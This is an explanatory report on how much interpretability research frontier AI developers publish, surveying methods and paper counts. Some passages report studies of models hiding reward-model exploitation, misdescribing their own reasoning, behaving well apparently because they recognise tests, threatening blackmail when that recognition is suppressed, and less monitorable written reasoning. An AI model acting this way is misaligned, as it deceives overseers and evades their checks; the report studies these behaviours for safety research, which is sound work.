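# How much interpretability research frontier AI developers publish, compared with their product releases

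## What counts as interpretability research, and what is it compared with?

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by studying what happens inside it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models, all publish some. They also sell those models, and people who worry about the balance between the two activities compare them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that interpretability gets less attention than the "constant deluge of model releases". He is an interested party, since he says in the same essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Testing his complaint requires rules for what counts as interpretability and what counts as a release, and neither rule is obvious.

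### Why the builders cannot read their own models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure turns the text into numbers and passes these through many layers. Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word.

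Developers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, rather than choosing the weights by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as often saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

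The developer can look up any weight in the network, but the weights aren't labelled. A few neurons (single units in the network) each stand for one thing, but most respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. On this account, "Texas" is a pattern over many neurons, and the same neurons take part in the patterns for other concepts.

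Even a fully decoded mechanism can look strange. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard school method of carrying the 1, which it did not use. This is probably because it learned to explain sums from text that people wrote but had to learn to do them on its own.

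### Interpretability, mechanistic interpretability and explainability

Explainability is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any attempt to give people understandable reasons for a model's output, whether or not it involves examining the model's internals. Amodei cites mortgage decisions as a field where the law requires explanations. A lender could explain a refusal without looking inside the model by rerunning the application with a higher income, seeing it approved, and telling the applicant that income was the obstacle.

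Interpretability research, as this report uses the term, requires looking inside the model. A saliency map is a simple example. After a model classifies a photograph as a dog, software works backwards through the network to compute how strongly each pixel affected the answer, then shades the picture to show which parts mattered.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the internal features and computations that produce a model's output. Amodei gives an example from early work on image models, in which researchers found a neuron that detected cars and traced how it did so. The neuron combined signals from wheel detectors firing below the car with other visual signals. A saliency map could have highlighted the wheels, but it would not have shown how the neuron combined these signals.

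The term has a history that makes it awkward to count with. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its first public use to a series of posts that OpenAI researchers, Olah among them, began in 2020. Olah wanted to set his work apart from saliency methods, which were then dominant in computer vision and under growing suspicion. The label has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in circulation:

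- research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- whatever comes out of the particular community that grew up around Olah's programme;
- the whole field of interpretability, especially for language models.

The third meaning depends on who wrote a paper, not on its methods. Two papers that use the same technique can therefore be classified differently because one team came from AI safety and the other from computational linguistics, where people had been doing similar work for years.

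Experts who define the term by method also disagree. Sharkey and colleagues treat the search for human concepts inside a model as one of the field's two main approaches. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions, and excludes concept-based work. A paper that searches a model's activations for signs of deception counts under the first definition but may well not count under the second.

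Three tools come up so often in this literature that it is worth knowing roughly how each works.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To look for the concept "this request is dangerous", a researcher collects dangerous and harmless requests, records the model's activations on each, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on requests that weren't in its training data, the activations carry information about danger. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, because a probe only detects a correlation. Researchers also can't use a probe to find a concept they haven't thought to look for.

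A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Rebuilding the activations this way loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, after which GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

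A circuit is a group of connected components or features that together carry out a task. Anthropic's standard example is a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researchers tested this chain by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This kind of intervention distinguishes a circuit from an explanation that is only plausible. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation.

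### Written reasoning as a borderline case

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading the chain of thought takes much less work than tracing circuits, but people disagree about whether it counts as interpretability because they disagree about what is "inside" a model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the best reason for counting chain-of-thought research as interpretability. In the standard architecture, information flows upwards through the layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the words already written. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text. For hard problems, the chain of thought serves as working memory, so it is part of the computation,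 much as activations are.

But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes described running a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains of thought on whether a person can follow them and whether they contain all the reasoning needed for the answer. It does not measure whether they reflect the model's actual reasoning, so a chain could score well on both and still misreport what the network did.

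Researchers who count papers have not settled whether work on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, counts as interpretability research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) discusses chain of thought under "Honest AI", which it keeps separate from mechanistic interpretability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category, "Interpretability and Transparency", whose description covers methods for explaining behaviour and clarifying decisions but does not mention written reasoning.

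Under the definition at the start of this section, a study of a model's chain of thought counts as interpretability research only if it checks the text against the model's activations. Korbak and colleagues propose checking whether tools that examine the model's internals also identify the words that matter to someone monitoring the chain. If a company moved its researchers from circuits to chains of thought, a count that excluded text-only studies would show a decline in interpretability research, while a count that included them would show no change.

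### Where the research appears

Developers publish in at least five forms. The last one in the table is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| Form | Ease of counting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference paper | Easy | It has a date, named authors and affiliations, and databases index it |
| Preprint (a paper posted without waiting for peer review) | Easy | It has the same details, though a journal version may turn up later as a duplicate |
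| Research post on the developer's own website | Harder | It may be a short note or a full-length paper, and databases often miss it |
| Open tool or dataset | Hard | It has no natural unit: a release of 100 sparse autoencoders could count as one item or 100 |
| Section of a system card | Hard | It sits inside a longer document, usually without a title or authors of its own |

Forms that are awkward to count, such as research posts and online reports, are a significant part of this field. Mechanistic interpretability got its name in a research post, and some of its early researchers published another series of online reports after moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, so they collected the company's output from its website.

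Even on a developer's own site, the number of publications depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's post on tracing Claude's thoughts introduces two papers, so counting the post and the papers gives three items. Strauss and colleagues exclude blog posts that merely duplicate papers, so their rule would give two. Counting by research project might give one.

Strauss and colleagues explicitly exclude system cards. Delaney and colleagues count only papers, and they acknowledge that this may be a significant limitation. Korbak and colleagues want developers to use system cards to report how far a model's written reasoning can be monitored, but doing so would add nothing to a developer's total in either count.

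### Frontier developers and product releases

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. "At or near" is vague, so different studies cover different companies. Delaney and colleagues focus on companies whose models need tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train, a threshold that quickly becomes outdated as budgets grow. They choose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, citing the size of their training runs, the citations their research attracts and the quality of their chatbots in 2024. They acknowledge that Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would qualify on some of the same grounds. Strauss and colleagues include Meta and Microsoft, and count Google and DeepMind as one company.

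A product release is a new model or product that a company makes available to customers. The counting rule matters even more for releases than for papers, because one model can reach customers by several routes. Strauss and colleagues distinguish the developer's own application, such as ChatGPT, from access through an API, a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. They draw this distinction because safeguards in the application may be missing from the API, but it also affects the count. If a company launches one model family in three sizes, each in its application and through its API, that could count as one release, three, or six. Any claim that releases outnumber interpretability papers therefore has no clear meaning without a stated counting rule.

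### Research done, published, good and prioritised

People who ask how much interpretability research a company does may want to know how much it does, how much it publishes, how good the work is, or how highly the company prioritises it. Published output directly measures only how much the company publishes. Using it to judge the other three requires assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

Companies don't publish all the research they do, because of secrecy and inertia. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a model more capable, which gives a company a reason to keep it from competitors, and that some teams would rather not write papers. The share that goes unpublished probably differs between subjects. They regard mechanistic interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on defending models against attack could help attackers.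 If they are right, interpretability makes up a larger share of what companies publish than of what they study.

Paper counts do not measure quality, and citations measure it poorly. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 64 generative AI papers between January 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for its share of the authors, and Microsoft with 369. OpenAI's papers had about 17,700 citations and Microsoft's about 12,000, so ranking the two companies by citations instead of papers would reverse their order. A heavily cited paper is influential but may still be wrong. Asking specialists to judge quality is also difficult, because the field has no agreed test. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics among the main obstacles to mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers seldom compare their tools with rival methods on tasks they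 have not hand-picked, and that when they do, the tools have not proved consistently useful.

Priority is the hardest of the four to judge from a list of publications, because it concerns what a company gives up to do the research. It shows in staff, computing power, and whether a worrying finding can delay a launch. Two companies' lists could look the same, with twenty papers each, even if the work took a tenth of the researchers at one and a fiftieth at the other.

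## What have Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published on interpretability?

Anthropic has published most of its interpretability research as long web articles, many of them about its own commercial models. Google DeepMind's largest contributions are free sets of tools for Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. OpenAI's work is more scattered, ranging from a 2020 series on image models to small language models it trained in 2025 to be easy to interpret.

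### From toy models to Claude 3 Sonnet

The oldest of these works is OpenAI's Circuits thread, a series on image models that Olah and his colleagues published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. After moving to Anthropic, Olah and others started a sequel on language models in December 2021. Distill was on hiatus, so they built their own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they could also post interactive articles. Much of Anthropic's research has since appeared there rather than in a journal.

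The first articles dealt with networks far too small to be useful. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) reverse-engineered toy versions of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. An article from March 2022 examined induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. It explored the hypothesis that these heads are the main way a model picks up patterns from its prompt. *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) used networks small enough to show exactly how a neuron comes to respond to several unrelated things.

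Anthropic and other researchers were trying sparse autoencoders as a way to undo superposition at about the same time. In October 2023, Anthropic trained one on a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret. A one-layer model can't do much, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a real product. In May 2024, Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In its summary, preserved in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's announcements, Anthropic reported many interpretable features, some of which "appear to be safety-relevant". Anthropic also strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public chat with the resulting model, which kept bringing up the bridge.

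Anthropic still works on sparse autoencoders, as two 2026 notes in *Circuits Updates* show. Goel, Kauvar and Turner use a feature's connections to later parts of the network to predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. Der, Kamath and Thompson try a version of sparse autoencoders that works on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Both notes open with a request that readers treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. The theory behind the method is in dispute. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls his work solid but partly overstated.

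### Circuit tracing

A list of features shows which concepts are active in a model, but not how the model gets from one to the next. Anthropic addressed this in two papers published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small production model.

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for part of the network. This substitute, a transcoder, is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations at one point. It uses only a few active features at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so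 they test it by intervening on that model, as in the swap of Texas for California.

The Dallas and addition examples come from this work. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits when it gets the same prompt in three languages. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model in some sense planned ahead, even though it produces one word at a time. At the end of the first line, which ended in "grab it", its activations already represented possible rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit".

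The weak point is the transcoder, which can reach the right output by a different route from the original network. The graph then describes the transcoder and not Claude. Anthropic published a note on this problem in August 2025, using a toy model. A week earlier, it had extended the graphs to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, which the first graphs left unexplained. Outsiders can't run such checks on Claude because they don't have its weights, but they can try the method on other networks. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, tries it on a case where researchers already knew the right answer.

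Two more studies followed in October 2025. One described the geometry a model uses for a counting task, and the other reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

### Anthropic in 2026: putting activations into words

Circuit diagrams take hours to read. Much of what Anthropic published in 2026 aims at something quicker.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what the model writes. A representation of desperation, for example, can change a model's behaviour whether or not the model feels anything. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain introduction to the paper, suggests that models may naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human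 psychology because training pushes them to act like a character with human traits.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The second receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. The description takes the place of the list of feature strengths in the middle of a sparse autoencoder.

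The researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. Both copies are first trained on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

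A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the practice stage, the score rose while the text degenerated into gibberish. The researchers therefore looked in several places for other evidence that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and used a tool to describe the model's activations in words. The description included a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some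 of the lines were garbled.

A second case is more persuasive because nobody had thought to ask the question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as "really" Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

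They also looked for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so in its text. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool flagged such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the tool flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On one evaluation, which tempts the model to blackmail someone, the tool found fewer signs than appeared in the model's own text, apparently because the researchers applied it to only fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) of each long response.

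In the last test, AI agents with different sets of tools investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 whose hidden flaw the researchers already knew. Colleagues had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the new tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's older method, didn't reliably help in any configuration. However, the team trained both tools on general text, and earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders did help when their training data included documents about the biases. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, using a marking scheme that the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from model internals.

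Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The descriptions sometimes contain falsehoods, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. The copy that writes them is a language model whose workings nobody fully understands, and it could infer things that aren't in the activation. It also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens are too long to process in full.

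### The "workspace" paper of July 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs much less compute. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

The calculation starts from a small change to the activations at one layer. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations, both at the same word and at later ones. A table of derivatives, the Jacobian, records the size of each shift. The researchers compute it over a thousand prompts and average:

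J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is that position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), then applying the model's usual last step for turning final activations into words, produces a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to use a word from whatever the model is doing with the concept in one prompt.

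Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks of the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one experiment, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answers 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, one edit that swaps "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

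Some of the link between the lens and the model's words is built in, since the lens selects patterns for their effect on words. The researchers acknowledge this, and a further experiment addresses it better. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, scaled to the same strength, the new concept reached the top five in 5% of trials.

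The researchers compare these patterns to a "global workspace", the neuroscientific idea of a small shared channel that many brain processes can read. Deleting the most active patterns left Claude fluent and able to recall facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. The researchers don't claim that a language model has an equivalent of the whole brain architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes commentary from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory. Anthropic invited this commentary, which is not independent peer review.

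In the safety experiment with the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 behaved well, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Part of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the summary for general readers, is bolder than the paper. In it the company claims that Claude, when asked about its thoughts, will report the contents of the "J-space", Anthropic's name for the set of patterns that the lens finds. In the paper's test with planted concepts, the model reported the right one in a majority of trials, which is a weaker claim. The paper also lists several other limits:

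- the basic lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in a web page or document) appears as two separate words;
- it shows that "spider" and "legs" are present, but not how the model relates them;
- in roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise.

Gurnee and colleagues don't think it is safe to rely on the lens alone for monitoring. Claude's well-practised skills bypass these patterns, and a bad habit that training reinforced often enough might too.

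*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, confirms the change of direction. For years, the team's main aim was to break a network into parts and understand its mechanisms completely. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and if that trend continues, people who monitor models will have to look inside them.

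### Google DeepMind: tools for Gemma

Google DeepMind's two main interpretability releases are sets of tools, and most of the findings are left to the people who use them. The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, was a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Google stressed in its announcement, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, that people could explore features in an interactive demo without writing code. Many university groups lack the computing power to train sparse autoencoders across a whole model, so a ready-made set lets them skip the most computationally demanding step.

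Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, on 19 December 2025. The team's technical post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, lists sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of every model, up to the largest, which has 27 billion weights. It also lists crosscoders, which search for features that stay the same from one layer to the next, and cross-layer transcoders, the type of substitute network that Anthropic used in circuit tracing. The release gives outsiders the parts they need to run something close to Anthropic's method on a model they can download.

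The second release is also better suited to studying chatbots. The first stage of training produces a model that only continues text, and a later stage teaches it to follow instructions. Every sparse autoencoder for a first-stage Gemma 3 model comes with a version adjusted to the instruction-following model. This helps because many of the behaviours people worry about appear in conversation. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hallucinations as examples.

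Both sets of tools are for Gemma, not Gemini, Google's more capable commercial model family. A feature in Gemma 3 may have a counterpart in Gemini, but someone would have to examine Gemini's internals to find out.

By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team had stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, after reporting disappointing results on practical tasks in an earlier progress post. It still released a far more complete set of them. That makes sense as a service to other researchers, but the size of the release is a poor guide to what the team itself was working on in 2025.

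### OpenAI: from neuron labels to sparse models

In OpenAI's next large project after the Circuits thread, researchers tried to automate the labelling of neurons. In 2023, they had GPT-4 write short explanations of what the neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, respond to. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a text, then comparing the predictions with the neuron's real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can capture. Anthropic has since used a similar idea in its natural language autoencoders, scoring a description by how well another model can rebuild the original activity from it.

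In 2024, OpenAI moved from studying neurons to studying features, as Anthropic had. It trained the sparse autoencoder that Sharkey and colleagues cite, which has 16 million features, on GPT-4. This showed that the method could run on one of OpenAI's largest models, though it lost a lot of information.

OpenAI then used these features to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers elsewhere had discovered the effect. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause by comparing a model before and after such training. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the procedure. It first selects the features whose activity differs most between the two versions, then tests whether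 they affect the model's answers, because a feature can change a lot during training without affecting what the model says. The features that mattered corresponded to "personas", or kinds of character, including a toxic one. This fits the idea that the training brought out an unpleasant character the model could already imitate, rather than teaching it many separate bad habits.

The follow-up by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (1 December 2025) uses attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. This brings OpenAI's tools closer to explaining why a model wrote a particular sentence, which somebody investigating an incident would want to know.

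OpenAI's other project of late 2025, described in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (13 November 2025), instead trained networks to be readable from the start. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how the researchers trained models with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. For simple behaviours, they could then isolate small circuits that a person can understand and that are enough to produce the behaviour.

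This result is cleaner than any that sparse autoencoders have delivered on a commercial model, but removing more connections from a model of a given size makes it less capable as well as easier to read. Larger models get a better trade-off, but the researchers haven't kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of active connections, and commercial models have many billions. The work therefore explains small models built for the purpose, and nobody yet knows whether a useful product could be built that way. The researchers also have preliminary results on using the approach to explain ordinary, densely connected models, and those would matter more if they hold up.

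There is less on record from OpenAI for 2026. In February, Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) page let the public browse one of the sparse models. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than an earlier model's, but a study of written text alone isn't interpretability research as defined here. In late November, OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* featured a method for sampling conversations in safety tests and an essay by Jakub Pachocki on the challenge of keeping AI aligned, neither of which is about interpretability. The blog carries only informal updates, though, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the company's research.

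### Code, trained tools and weights

An outsider who wants to repeat an interpretability study needs the code, the trained tool (such as a sparse autoencoder) and the model's weights. Retraining the tool from the code can be expensive, and using it requires running the model to get activations.

Of the three developers, Google DeepMind has released the most complete set of materials. Gemma's weights are public, the trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders are free to download, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to a beginners' tutorial. Anyone with adequate hardware can check a claim about a Gemma feature on the model itself.

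Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it releases its methods for use on other companies' models. It released the training code for its natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. For the Jacobian lens, it published code and a demonstration on models with open weights. Outsiders can therefore check whether a method works in general, but not whether Claude contains what Anthropic reports. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave an even number when asked for an odd one, apparently because its instructions described a reward for even numbers. They note that the result doesn't seem to reproduce through the public API.

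OpenAI's policy on releasing models varies by project. It let outsiders inspect its small sparse models, which is easier to do when a model has no commercial value. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's weights, just as Anthropic hasn't published Claude's, so outsiders can't repeat the 2024 study on the model that made it interesting. They can study gpt-oss-20b, a small language model whose weights OpenAI has published.

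Much of this material is available on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and circuits without installing anything. Its updates for late 2025 and the first half of 2026 mention circuit tracing, Gemma Scope 2, gpt-oss-20b and weight-sparse transformers. The site may be more useful to a student than any single paper.

The table gives a selection of the main works, not a count. It leaves out most of Anthropic's shorter notes and many papers from all three companies.

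| Company | Year | Work | Model studied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Toy transformers | A way to reverse-engineer very small models |
| Anthropic | 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Toy networks | How one neuron comes to respond to unrelated things |
| Anthropic | 2023 | First large sparse autoencoder study | One-layer transformer | Many interpretable features |
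| Anthropic | 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | The same method works on a commercial model |
| Anthropic | 2025 | *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Diagrams of the steps behind single answers |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion concepts influence output |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Descriptions of activations in English, with some false details |
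| Anthropic | 2026 | Gurnee and colleagues | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A small set of patterns supports reports and multi-step reasoning |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Free sparse autoencoders |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Free tools for every layer of every model |
| OpenAI | 2020–21 | Circuits thread | Image models | Early circuits made of interpretable neurons |
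| OpenAI | 2023 | Automated neuron explanations | GPT-2 | A way to score labels, most of which scored poorly |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | GPT-4 | The method runs at scale but loses much information |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Persona features | Models before and after harmful training | Features for kinds of character drive broad misbehaviour |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Weight-sparse transformers | Small models trained for the purpose | Readable circuits for simple behaviours |

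## How many interpretability papers do the developers publish?

There is no official tally. In the most direct count, Delaney and colleagues found 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Anthropic wrote most of the 19, and the three companies together averaged about seven a year. Three larger counts cover more organisations, and two of them run to later years. Their headline figures for individual companies cover all safety research or all AI research, so they are mainly useful for judging whether 19 is a lot.

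### Nineteen papers in 31 months

Delaney and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of safety research companies were already doing, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid funding the same work. They read earlier research agendas, consulted experts and drew up 11 categories of "safe AI development", meaning technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. One category is mechanistic interpretability, which they define as developing tools that turn a model's weights into human concepts describing its beliefs and reasoning. This definition is fairly broad, since it doesn't require the causal, step-by-step account that stricter researchers ask for.

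They searched the three companies' websites by hand and ran a program over the main preprint server for machine learning. The program collected papers with certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or had such a first author. For Google, they counted only DeepMind's papers until April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the company's other large AI group. The total therefore excludes any interpretability research that Brain published before the merger.

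This produced 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues sorted them by title and abstract and used GPT-4o as a check. In a reply to a reader, they said that GPT-4o's categories were not final and that they had changed some of them. Each paper went into one category, even if several fitted. A paper that used interpretability tools to study power-seeking might be under power-seeking, so the count of 19 covers papers whose main subject is interpretability.

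Interpretability was the second-largest category, with 19 papers, or 24% of the total. The largest was human feedback, which covers research on better ways to use people's judgements in training, with 31 papers. Robustness, which concerns how models handle unusual or hostile inputs, had ten, and safety evaluations had nine. The other seven categories had at most three papers each, and two of them had none.

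The figures for individual companies are less consistent. In their text, Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 papers in the category, although their own count for the category is 19. The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version. They first reported 61 papers, then found that an error in their code had excluded others, and they seem not to have updated this sentence when they corrected the rest.

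If the correction added two interpretability papers and removed none, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19 (63% to 74%). The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because the error affected only the preprint search, which matters less for Anthropic because it publishes so much on its own website.

That leaves between five and seven papers for Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, or roughly one a year each. The real gap was smaller because, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, their searches missed some of Google DeepMind's papers. Their public spreadsheet lists every paper they counted, so readers can find the exact split there.

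### Interpretability within everything the companies publish

The 24% is a share of safety papers. Delaney and colleagues didn't count papers on other subjects, so their data can't show what share of a company's total research is on interpretability. Strauss and colleagues did include other subjects when they compared five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

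They began by searching OpenAlex for titles and abstracts containing at least one of eight terms, including "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "foundation model". They counted all research they collected from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI research. An Anthropic article about a toy network therefore qualifies even if it uses none of the terms, while a Google DeepMind paper about an image classifier qualifies only if one of them appears in its title or abstract.

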